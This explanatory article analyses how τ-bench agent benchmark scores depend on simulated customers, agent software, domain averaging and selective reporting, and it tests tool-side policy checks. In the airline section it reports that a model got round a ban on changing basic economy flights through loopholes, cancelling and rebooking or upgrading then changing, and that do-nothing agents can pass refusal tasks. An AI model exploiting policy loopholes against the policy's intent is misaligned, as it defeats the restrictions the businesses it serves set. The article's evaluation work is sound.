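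Xiao and Cai use a stricter rule. They replace an answer only if the policy and the facts available to the model determine the new one. Otherwise, they mark the case as unresolved or explicitly exclude it. This rule would remove the certificate from the airline answer key because the policy clearly forbids it. The cancellation supposedly approved by phone would remain unresolved unless the policy specified how to treat such claims. Xiao and Cai also rejected one of their own proposed corrections as a false alarm after rereading the source.

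Removing faulty tasks also makes the score less precise. With 26 airline tasks instead of 50, the standard error of a 60% score from a single run rises from 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Repairing the tasks avoids this problem. Where repair isn't possible, a developer can publish the score with and without the disputed tasks and give the reason for each exclusion.

Deleting all 19 tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing would stop a do-nothing agent from scoring points, but it would also remove many of the tests of whether an agent refuses a forbidden request that the tool would allow. A better solution is to keep the tasks and require evidence that the agent looked up the reservation and told the customer why it was refusing. Until a benchmark does that, developers can publish the do-nothing agent's score next to their own agent's score.

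## How much of the score depends on the simulated user and the test software?

A τ-bench score depends on which language model plays the customer, even when the answer keys are correct and the tools work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a guide to training an open model, tests four agents with three simulated users. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer, the retail success rate of one agent, GLM-4.5-Air, rose from 57.0% to 80.7%. The agent, tasks and tools were the same both times.

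### How a simulated customer changes the result

If the simulated customer, Mei Davis, never asks how much each option would save her, the agent has no reason to mention $41.64, and the trial fails even though the agent did everything she asked. If she instead gives all her requests and preferences in her first message, the agent no longer has to ask for them.

A simulator can also depart from its instruction, for example by accepting the exchange even though the return saves more. The final database then doesn't match the answer key, and the trial scores 0. The simulator can also send the stop marker too early. If the agent hasn't yet called the return tool, the trial fails. But on an airline task where the right outcome is to change nothing, an early stop can let the trial pass even if the agent was about to make a forbidden change.

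Simulator errors are common. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a sample where gpt-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. The reviewers found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of conversations in retail, 47% in airline and 16% in telecom. Most were harmless, but the rate of critical errors, which prevented the agent from completing the task, was 12% in retail and 13% in airline. The paper gives two figures for critical errors in telecom, 6% in the text and zero in a table caption.

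Newer models still make these errors. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same kind, used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge candidate simulators. With one of the agents, a GLM-5.2 simulator made at least one error in 62.8% of conversations and an error that affected the result in 23.9%. A language model counted these errors, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the human reviewers' figures.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) compares how much different simulator errors matter, using the same GPT-5.5 agent throughout. The agent's success rate averaged 51.5 percentage points lower in conversations where the simulator departed from its goal, an error that occurred 134 times. The most common error, revealing information too early, occurred 480 times. The agent's success rate averaged only 4.3 points lower in those conversations, and the median difference was slightly positive.

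These are correlations, and an agent's mistake may sometimes lead the simulator away from its goal. Surprisingly, early disclosure didn't clearly help the agent, perhaps because an agent that learns of a customer's fallback option at the start is more likely to settle for it.

A high agent score doesn't show that the simulated user behaved well. In telecom, the GPT-5.5 agent scored 94.7% whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini simulated the customer. On the benchmark's separate scale for user behaviour, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.474 and the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.737.

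### The same agent with different simulated users

The *Rufus-Air* test covered three τ²-bench domains with four trials per task. In every domain, each of the four agents scored highest when Sonnet 5 simulated the user. The rankings changed less than the scores. The agents ranked in the same order in telecom with every simulator, and the Rufus-Air model always came first in retail, although its lead with Sonnet 5 was only 0.2 points.

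But changing the simulated user can also reverse a ranking. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026), the technical report on a Korean model, gives τ²-bench results for three agents with two simulated users.

| Domain | Agent | GPT-4.1 as the user | GPT-5.1 as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | 71.6% | 67.2% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 78.1% | 73.6% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 51.4% | 58.4% |
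| Telecom | HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | 65.1% | 92.3% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 20.5% | 24.2% |

In telecom, HyperCLOVA goes from 15.8 points behind GPT-5.1 to 11.1 points ahead. The simulated user carries out part of the repair in this domain, so its skill probably matters more than in other domains, but that doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 gained almost nothing. GPT-5.1's 4.5-point drop in retail is only about five tasks and could be chance if each task ran once, but HyperCLOVA's 27-point gain in telecom is much too large to be chance.

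In other experiments, the differences fall between these extremes. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a GPT-4o agent three times on all 115 retail tasks with each of four simulators. The agent's average success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *UserProxyBench*, the GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%.

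The choice of simulator doesn't always matter this much. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an agent has to recognise when a task is impossible or lacks information and ask the user for help. When different models played the user, a GPT-5.5 agent's two success scores varied with standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points. Of 312 simulated replies, 4 were incorrect. A simulator that mainly answers specific questions probably has fewer chances to make mistakes than one that must pursue a customer's goal through a whole conversation.

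An agent can also adapt to the simulator used in its training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two copies of a small Qwen model on τ²-bench retail tasks, one with gpt-oss-20b as the simulated customer and one with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each copy outscored the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 points for gpt-oss-20b and 8.8 for gpt-oss-120b. Each copy was trained only once, and the advantage depended on when training stopped. Still, a developer who trains and tests with the same simulator may report a gain that partly disappears with another one.

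Changing the test can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues caution that when they switched the conversations from English to other languages, the simulated user's behaviour may have changed along with the agent's.

### Simulated and human customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on all 165 original τ-bench tasks. It recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers, and three people attempted each task with a GPT-5.2 agent. Then 31 language models played the customers in the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, at a rate as high as 77.8%.

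The people wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. They used polite phrases such as "please" and "thanks" in 15.3% of messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. In one retail task, a participant returning an air purifier gave just his name and zip code, had to identify himself a second time, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked about the order. That conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the same customer and wrote in complete sentences.

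Neither figure is a precise estimate of success with real customers. The participants were playing a role, and some may have misread an instruction that a real customer would not need, which could make the human success rate too low. But Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to check how well each person played the role and kept only the conversations that passed, which may have removed some of the confused customers who make an agent's job hard. The tasks also included the faulty ones described in the previous section, although the faults were the same for people and simulators.

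A lower agent score doesn't make a simulator more realistic either. Four of the 31 models were trained specifically to imitate people or play characters, and the agent did worse with each of them than with the human participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex role-playing instructions.

Seshadri and colleagues tested fewer tasks with a wider range of people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most of their nine groups had about 40 people, each of whom attempted four tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and 50.0% of those in which GPT-4o played the customer.

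This small overall gap combines larger ones in opposite directions. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated trials, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had passed three of the five (60%). The first difference arises partly from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five trials about a third of the time. Bad luck in the simulated trials can't explain the fall from 60% to 39%, although there were only three tasks at each level of simulated success.

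The agent also succeeded more often with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English (50.6% of conversations) than with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The overall difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not significant. A company that tests its agent with one simulator would see a single average and could miss that the agent serves one group of customers badly.

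Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. In the conversations with people, they judged the user alone responsible for 62.2% of the failures and the agent alone for 24.5%. With simulators, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. Some of the human errors were misunderstandings that a good agent might have noticed and cleared up, so a company may want its test to include them.

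### Making simulators more realistic

Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less realistic overall. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and become frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, its messages became less polite and revealed less at the start. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice the human rate, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

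When Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be less polite, 11 of their 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity to the prompt than it seems, because with only five trials, a task with a true success rate of 50% would move to a different level about 75% of the time if the test were rerun unchanged.

A simulator that behaves more like real users may not produce a success rate closer to theirs. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) presents a method for matching simulators to real users, who had a 61% success rate on τ²-bench. The method often made behaviour more faithful, but when the underlying model was Llama, a plain simulator with no persona came closest to 61%. A simulator's behaviour and the success rate it produces therefore need separate checks. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares six simulators with 351 real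 sessions and gives τ²-bench's gpt-4.1 simulator 59 out of 100, against 70 for the best. The gpt-4.1 simulator scored 82 for how closely its behaviour matched that of users as a population, but only 33 on a measure based on how satisfied real users were with nine agents.

### Agent design and tool-call errors

The software around the agent also affects its score. The original τ-bench comes with four agent designs. In the tool-calling design, the model issues calls in a structured format called JSON. If the JSON is malformed, the trial ends, and if the model issues several calls at once, the software runs only the first. The ReAct design lets a trial continue after malformed JSON. A misplaced bracket could therefore fail an otherwise perfect Mei Davis conversation in the tool-calling design but do no lasting harm in the ReAct design.

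Zhang and colleagues ran all four designs on the same 15 retail tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the customer each time.

| Agent design | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot (adds example conversations) | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act (no written reasoning) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

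ReAct had the lowest score with every model, so its tolerance of malformed calls can't have been the main influence on these results. The ranking of the models also changes, since GPT-4o ties with Sonnet 4.6 under Act but comes last under ReAct.

The sizes of the differences are uncertain because each task ran only once per design. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet 4.6 with tool-calling, two of the 15 tasks changed from fail to pass, raising its score from 0.733 to 0.867. No single difference between a model's best and worst designs was statistically significant. The rules for malformed calls, however, are written into the code and apply in every trial.

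Ending a trial when the model writes a malformed tool call lowers pass^k more than pass^1. Suppose a model writes a malformed call in 2% of trials and otherwise always succeeds. Its pass^1 is 98%, but its pass^8 is 85%. If the software let the model correct the call, both could be 100%.

### What simulator errors do to pass^k

Pass^k counts a simulator's failure as the agent's failure, and one such failure in k trials is enough to fail the task. The next table applies the critical error rates that Barres and colleagues found to a perfect agent, using the 6% figure for telecom and assuming that errors are equally likely on every task.

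| Domain | Critical simulator errors | Highest possible pass^1 | Highest possible pass^4 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 12% | 88% | 60% | 36% |
| Airline | 13% | 87% | 57% | 33% |
| Telecom | 6% | 94% | 78% | 61% |

If the simulated user's errors instead always happened on the same tasks, pass^4 and pass^8 would have the same ceiling as pass^1. The real ceilings lie in between and depend on the simulated user. Part of a good agent's apparent inconsistency may therefore come from the simulated user.

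An easy simulator raises the score, and pass^k magnifies that effect too. If a cooperative simulated customer raises the success rate on a task from 70% to 80%, pass^8 nearly triples, from 6% to 17%.

Even so, simulators are the only practical way to repeat trials on this scale. Running each of the 375 text tasks in τ³-bench four times requires 1,500 conversations per agent. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four retail tasks. At that pace, the 1,500 conversations would take participants more than 200 hours for every new model. A simulator starts afresh each time, but people remember what they did, so each repeat of a task would need a new participant.

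Zhou and colleagues propose that developers compare agents broadly with simulators, then have people play the customer in a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain and report whether the ranking still holds. Three or four people per task would be enough to estimate pass^3 or pass^4 with human customers. Running the full test with a second simulator costs much less than using people and can reveal a result that depends on the first simulator, like HyperCLOVA's in telecom.

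Developers can also review trajectories for simulator errors and rerun the affected trials. As with answer keys, they need to review passes as well as failures.

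## How does the choice of domains change the headline number?

A developer that tests a model on several domains can publish each score or combine them into one headline number. The combined number depends on which domains go into it and how much each one counts.

Suppose an agent's success rate in τ³-bench is 70% on the 50 airline tasks, 92% on the 114 retail tasks, 99% on the 114 telecom tasks and 25% on the 97 banking tasks.

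| Domains included | Average with equal weight per domain | Average with equal weight per task |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Retail and telecom | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Airline, retail and telecom | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| All four | 71.5% | 73.9% |

The table contains six different headline numbers for one agent, and all of them are correct. A developer could publish 99.0% or 71.5% without running more trials or changing any results.

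### Two ways to average

The equal-weight average adds up the domain scores and divides by the number of domains. For airline, retail and telecom, this gives:

(70 + 92 + 99) / 3 = 87.0

The task-weighted average multiplies each score by the number of tasks in its domain before adding, then divides by the total number of tasks:

(70 × 50 + 92 × 114 + 99 × 114) / 278 = 90.9

The second average is higher because the agent's weakest domain is also the smallest. Airline makes up 18% of the 278 tasks but a third of the equal-weight average, in which one airline task counts as much as 2.3 retail tasks.

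Task weighting follows the usual definition of pass^k, which is an average over tasks. Weighting domains equally stops a large domain from dominating the result, but it also makes the result more sensitive to chance variation in a small one. If each task runs once, the standard error in this example is 2.3 percentage points with equal weighting and 1.6 with task weighting.

The choice of weighting matters more when every repeat must succeed. If all the tasks within a domain were equally hard for the agent, its pass^4 would be 24% in airline, 72% in retail and 96% in telecom. The equal-weight average would be 64% and the task-weighted average 73%, so the gap would grow from 4 points to 9.

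Differences of this size can decide a ranking. The *TAU3-Bench* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, lists one number per model: 72.9% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 70.7% for Qwen3.6 Plus and 70.6% for GLM-5.1. First and third place are 2.3 points apart, while the two averages for all four domains in the example differ by 2.4. If the developers averaged their domains differently, that alone could explain the order.

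### Scores for the same model in different domains

The invented scores for the three older domains are close to the best real ones. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The highest score on the site's *Tau2 Retail* page is 91.9%, for Opus 4.6, and the highest on its *Tau2 Airline* page is 76.5%, for the same LongCat model. All the scores on these pages are self-reported.

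The next table uses the developers' own documents. Its last column is the equal-weight average of whichever domains the developer published for that model.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average of published domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 64.8% | 80.2% | 58.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 81.1% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | not published | 82.0% | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | not published | not published | 98.9% | 98.9% |
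| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 86.8% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 86.2% | 98% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 88.9% | 98.2% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not published | 91.9% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

Much of the apparent progress in the last column comes from leaving out harder domains. GPT-5.2's average is 10.3 points higher than GPT-5's, although it gained only 0.9 points in retail and 2.0 in telecom. On those two domains alone, Opus 4.5 averages 93.6%, about three points ahead of GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2's average in the last column is almost five points higher.

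OpenAI published scores in all three domains for both o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 38.5 points higher than o3 in telecom, 0.9 points higher in retail and 2.2 points lower in airline. Reporting only telecom would make GPT-5 look like a far better customer-service agent, while reporting only the other two would show almost no change. The airline difference equals about one task and could easily be chance, whereas the telecom difference is about 44 tasks.

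Telecom can also rank models differently from the other domains. In the table at the end of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), GPT-4.1 mini scores higher than GPT-4.1 in telecom, 44.0% to 34.0%, but 5 points lower in airline and 8 points lower in retail.

The newest models in the table, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, all score between 98% and 99.3% in telecom, a range of only about one and a half tasks out of 114. In retail, Opus 4.6 is 9.9 points ahead of GPT-5.2, or about 11 tasks. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 also lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 85.3% in retail and 98.0% in telecom. GPT-5.2 is therefore 0.7 points ahead of Gemini on telecom alone but 1.3 points behind on the average of the two domains.

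These near-perfect telecom scores apply only to models that reason at length before they act. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scores 64.3% in telecom and GPT-5.2 scores 57.2%. A company that needs quick replies might use that setting, where the headline 98.9% overstates GPT-5.4's score by about 35 points.

Banking is much harder than the three older domains. Sierra's post on the domain put the remaining headroom at about 63 points of pass^1, meaning the best agent succeeded about 37% of the time. Scores have risen since then. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, and its *τ³-Banking* lists Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. If the agent in the invented example matched the best of these scores on banking, its four-domain average would be 78.1% with equal weighting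 and 80.7% with task weighting. Including banking would still lower its average by about ten points either way.

### Which domains developers publish

OpenAI reported fewer domains with successive models. Its GPT-5 post highlighted telecom, where the model scored 97%, and put the airline and retail scores in a detailed table at the end. Two months earlier, Barres and colleagues had reported that no model exceeded 49% on telecom. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gave telecom and retail scores but left out airline "because of lower-quality ground truth grading", meaning errors in the answer keys. The GPT-5.4 post gave only a telecom score and didn't explain why retail was dropped. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* again quoted a telecom score, 98.0%.

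Anthropic also cut the number of domains it reported, but it published more. Its system card for Opus 4.5 gives scores for all three domains, plus a second airline score on a version Anthropic had corrected. For Opus 4.6, it published retail and telecom scores but left out airline, explaining that the benchmark's maintainers had not yet adopted fixes for the policy loopholes it had reported with Opus 4.5.

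The pattern is similar but weaker outside these two companies. On LLM Stats, the average score is 78.6% in telecom (30 models), 75.2% in retail (23 models) and 58.8% in airline (20 models), although these averages cover different sets of models. The tracker also omits some published results. Its second-highest airline score is 67.5%, but Anthropic reported 70.1% for Opus 4.5.

Independent summaries can use the same selection of domains. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking, was then a weighted average of ten tests. Telecom was the only τ-bench domain among them. A model that troubleshot phones very well but applied fare rules poorly would not have ranked lower for its mistakes with fare rules.

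Other sites publish an "overall" score, but the word has no fixed meaning. Wizwand's *Agentic Tool-use on τ2-Bench (Retail and Telecom)* gives Opus 4.5 an overall success rate of 85.79%, the plain average of its scores in two domains, 80.88% and 90.7%. Steel.dev, which also collects scores, gives the same model 70.2% without listing domain scores. Anthropic's own figures average 85.7% over three domains. This nearly matches Wizwand's number only by coincidence, because Wizwand leaves out airline and reports lower scores than Anthropic in the other two domains.

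The 15-point gap between the Steel.dev and Anthropic figures could have several causes. Adding a fourth domain with a score of about 24% would lower Anthropic's average from 85.7% to 70.2%, and a harder simulated user could have a similar effect. Readers can't tell which of these happened without the domain scores.

### Were the developers right to leave out airline?

Cuadron and colleagues estimated that faulty answer keys capped the original airline scores at about 70%, and Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored almost exactly that. On Anthropic's corrected version, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%, so the original test hid a difference of about ten points, or five tasks.

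An OpenAI employee posting as tedsanders on the forum Hacker News made a broader argument for telecom. The employee, who had written the relevant part of the GPT-5 post, conceded that OpenAI highlights the tests on which it looks good. But the employee argued that choosing telecom was not "unprincipled cherry picking", because the airline and retail domains compare the agent's work with one reference solution and can give a valid alternative a 0. Telecom came later and fixed some of these problems.

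The description of the scoring is largely right, since telecom accepts any repair that works, but reference solutions can't explain all of the lower retail scores. Cuadron and colleagues put the ceiling in retail at about 92%, and Opus 4.6 has since scored 91.9%. GPT-5.2 scored ten points lower. Different prompts and simulated users may explain part of that gap, but GPT-5.2 probably also made real mistakes that wouldn't show up in a telecom score. The argument for dropping retail is therefore much weaker than the one for dropping airline.

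A developer can also repair a faulty domain, as Anthropic did, but it is then changing a test used to score its own models. Some of Anthropic's corrections concerned loopholes it had noticed while testing Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 gained the most from the corrected version, with an increase of 17.7 points, compared with 14.9 for Opus 4.1 and 7.4 for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reduced this problem by publishing the original scores next to the corrected ones and submitting its fixes to Sierra, where outsiders could examine them.

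The loopholes themselves are a reason to keep the airline domain. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the correct response in the answer key is to refuse. Opus 4.5 sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one instead. In other trials it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin and then changed the flight. The policy allows upgrades, and it allows flight changes in the higher cabin. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the upgrade as an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution that the benchmark unfairly scored as a failure. The more cautious system card acknowledges that the model's actions conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy, and advises against using the airline domain to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

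Both documents make a fair point, since the agent broke no written rule but the airline would still have lost the restriction it wanted. A company would want to know about this behaviour before giving the model access to its bookings, and a table with only retail and telecom scores would not show it. Anthropic also found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that no route to a change was acceptable, which is useful to anyone writing such a policy.

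OpenAI left airline out of its GPT-5.2 results, but Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* reports an accuracy of 51.6% for the model in that domain. The test used the original benchmark with its faulty keys and different software, so its result should not be averaged with OpenAI's figures. Its outcome consistency score is 0.44. If that is again the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on 28 of the 50 tasks, and its pass^5 must be between 8% and 40%. Even at 40%, repeated success would be far less common than a telecom score of 98.7% suggests.

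The case for leaving out the airline domain has also weakened. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their reasons before March 2026, when Sierra corrected tasks in all three older domains for τ³-bench. Anthropic's reason for omitting airline from its Opus 4.6 results depended on the tasks not having been fixed. A developer that omits airline from a later model card would need to show that the corrected tasks are still faulty.

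### Prompts written for one domain

Developers sometimes adjust the prompts for some domains and not others, which makes the domain scores harder to compare. OpenAI added a brief, "generally helpful" instruction to GPT-5.2's system prompt in telecom to improve performance. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extra instructions about its known failure modes. In telecom, Anthropic also changed the simulated user's prompt so that the user would not end conversations incorrectly.

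GPT-4.1's telecom score was 34.0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 post and 43.6% in its GPT-5.4 post. The model was the same, so either OpenAI changed something else about the test, possibly by adding an instruction, or random variation was unusually large. The effect of such an instruction is probably smaller for the strongest models, since The Next Web reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% without prompt tuning.

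### What is the full distribution of tasks?

A headline score can cover every task in the benchmark if the developer publishes results for all the domains, but no averaging rule can make it reflect the mix of requests that a real business receives, because the tasks were written or generated rather than sampled from customer traffic.

The number of tasks in each domain depends largely on how the authors built it. If Barres and colleagues had kept all 2,285 of the telecom tasks they generated instead of 114, and the agent in the invented example still succeeded on 99% of them, its task-weighted average over the three older domains would be 98.1% instead of 90.9%, even though it would be no better at changing flights or exchanging pet beds. The counts of 114 telecom tasks and 50 airline tasks are not based on customer demand.

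Equal weighting doesn't solve this problem, because it treats requests about flights and phone repairs as equally common. The weights also change whenever the benchmark adds a domain, even if businesses still receive the same mix of requests. Airline counted for a third of the equal-weight average before the benchmark added banking, and now counts for a quarter.

A company can do better by choosing its own weights:

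expected success rate = sum of (share of requests × success rate on that kind of request)

Take a phone company that also sells handsets. If half its customers need technical support, 30% want to return or exchange something and 20% ask questions that require searching through the company's documents, it might weight the telecom, retail and banking scores accordingly. For the agent in the example:

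0.5 × 99 + 0.3 × 92 + 0.2 × 25 = 82.1

If the shares for technical support and document questions were 20% and 50% instead, the result would be 59.9%. The agent is the same in both cases, and neither result is close to the telecom-only headline of 99%. The same calculation works for pass^k, with each domain's pass^k in place of its success rate.

The result is still only a rough guide, because it depends on the benchmark's retail tasks being typical of the company's own returns, and a benchmark designer has reasons to include unusual requests. Many of the airline tasks, for example, test whether the agent refuses a forbidden request. If a much smaller share of a real airline's customers make such requests, refusals count too heavily in an estimate of that airline's overall success rate. The weighting may still be about right for finding serious mistakes, because one wrongful refund can do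 more harm than several failed lookups.

A company with records of past conversations can use them to estimate each domain's share of its requests and to write test cases for its most common and most expensive requests. For everyone else, the separate domain scores are more useful than any average of them, because readers can apply any set of weights to the scores but can't recover the scores from an average.

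## Can a domain score hide tasks where nothing stops a policy breach?

Even the score for a single domain is an average over tasks that carry different risks. In an *unguarded task*, a permissive tool would carry out a likely policy breach, so only the model's judgement prevents it. A company that sees only the domain score cannot tell if an agent does well on most tasks but badly on the unguarded ones.

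### Two cancellations

The retail cancellation tool enforces the policy itself. If an agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped, the tool returns an error and leaves the database unchanged. The agent can then explain the problem to the customer and may still pass the task.

The airline's cancellation tool doesn't block cancellations that break policy. If the agent wrongly cancels an uninsured economy ticket, the tool returns a normal response and the agent tells the customer that the ticket is cancelled.

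Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures in τ²-bench's airline domain left the wrong final database without a single tool error. Not all of these were policy breaches, since an agent that books the wrong flight also gets no error. To find out how much the breaches contributed, they added some of the missing checks and ran the tasks again.

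### Adding the missing checks

Each check is a short program that runs between the agent and a tool. When the agent makes a call that would change the database, the check reads the relevant records and compares the call with one policy rule. If the call breaks the rule, the check blocks it and sends the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else. The checks never change data and have no access to the answer key. They don't use a language model, so the same call on the same data always gets the same result.

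Reddy and colleagues used four checks and later audited them against the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution did not make the blocked change either. The table combines counts from several runs.

| Check | What it blocks | Blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation that the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flown flights protect | 161 | 100% |
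| Read first | Changing a record that the agent hasn't looked up | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy | 42 | 5% |
| Passengers | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The main test ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times with the checks and five times without. GPT-4.1 simulated the customer, and the tasks included τ²-bench's corrections to the answer keys. The checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2).

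Reddy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 15 new trials per task. The success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points, so luck in the first five trials can't explain the result. The interval, 4.1 to 21.3 points, was almost as wide as before because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

The gain is larger when every repeat must succeed.

| k | pass^k without checks | pass^k with checks |
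|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 33.2% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 29.4% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 26.0% |

With the checks, the agent passed 13 tasks all five times, up from 4. The checks also made the results more consistent. Two trials of the same task would give different results about 26% of the time without them and 18% with them. GPT-4o-mini apparently applied some rules in one conversation but not in the next, while a check applies its rule every time.

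In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks passed this task in all 16 trials, while agents without them passed at most one in 16. The check uses the reservation data, so the customer's claims don't affect it. A check can block a forbidden action, but it can't complete the task for the agent. In another task, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly triggered the same block without finding a permitted alternative, and it failed all five trials.

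Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation check. It was the only check whose removal lowered the success rate, but by only 2 points, far less than the total gain. Other checks may have blocked some of the same calls, so the removal test doesn't show how much the cancellation check contributed.

### Splitting the score by group

Because pass^k is an average over tasks, it can be split exactly between any two groups of tasks:

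pass^k = (share of tasks in group A × pass^k in A) + (share of tasks in group B × pass^k in B)

The formula holds for every k and doesn't require the trials to be independent. Reddy and colleagues split the tasks into those on which at least one check fired and those on which none did. They did this for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, which they also ran five times per task with and without the same four checks.

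| Agent | Group | Tasks | pass^1 without checks | pass^1 with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A check fired | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| | No check fired | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| | All | 50 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | A check fired | 18 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| | No check fired | 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% |
| | All | 50 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

For GPT-5.2 without checks, the calculation is:

(18/50 × 33.3) + (32/50 × 76.9) = 61.2

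GPT-5.2 succeeded only a third of the time on the 18 tasks where a check later fired, and more than three-quarters of the time on the others. A company that saw only the overall score of 61.2% might expect its agent to handle about three in five requests of any kind correctly. In a task-weighted average over the three older domains, those 18 tasks would carry only 6.5% of the weight.

The gains were also concentrated where the checks fired. GPT-4o-mini passed 31 more trials with the checks than without, 25 of them in the group where a check fired. The 5-point rise in its other group could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 passed 30 more trials in the group where a check fired and 4 fewer in the other group.

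In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) split the tasks similarly and reported pass^4. They translated the airline policy into several dozen formal rules and ran three models four times on each task, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing the customer. The table shows scores without the rules enforced. "Blocked" tasks are those where the rules blocked at least one call in a separate set of trials.

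| Agent | Blocked tasks | pass^1 | pass^4 | Other tasks | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 45.8% | 8.3% | 38 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 36.8% | 5.3% | 31 | 79.0% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 12.5% | 0% | 48 | 85.4% | 79.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 passed 32 of the 50 tasks in all four trials, an overall pass^4 of 64%, but only one of the 32 was among the 12 blocked tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 17 tasks in all four trials, and only one of them was a blocked task. Both agents were fairly reliable on most of the domain but almost never on the tasks where they were liable to break a rule.

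### What a fired check identifies

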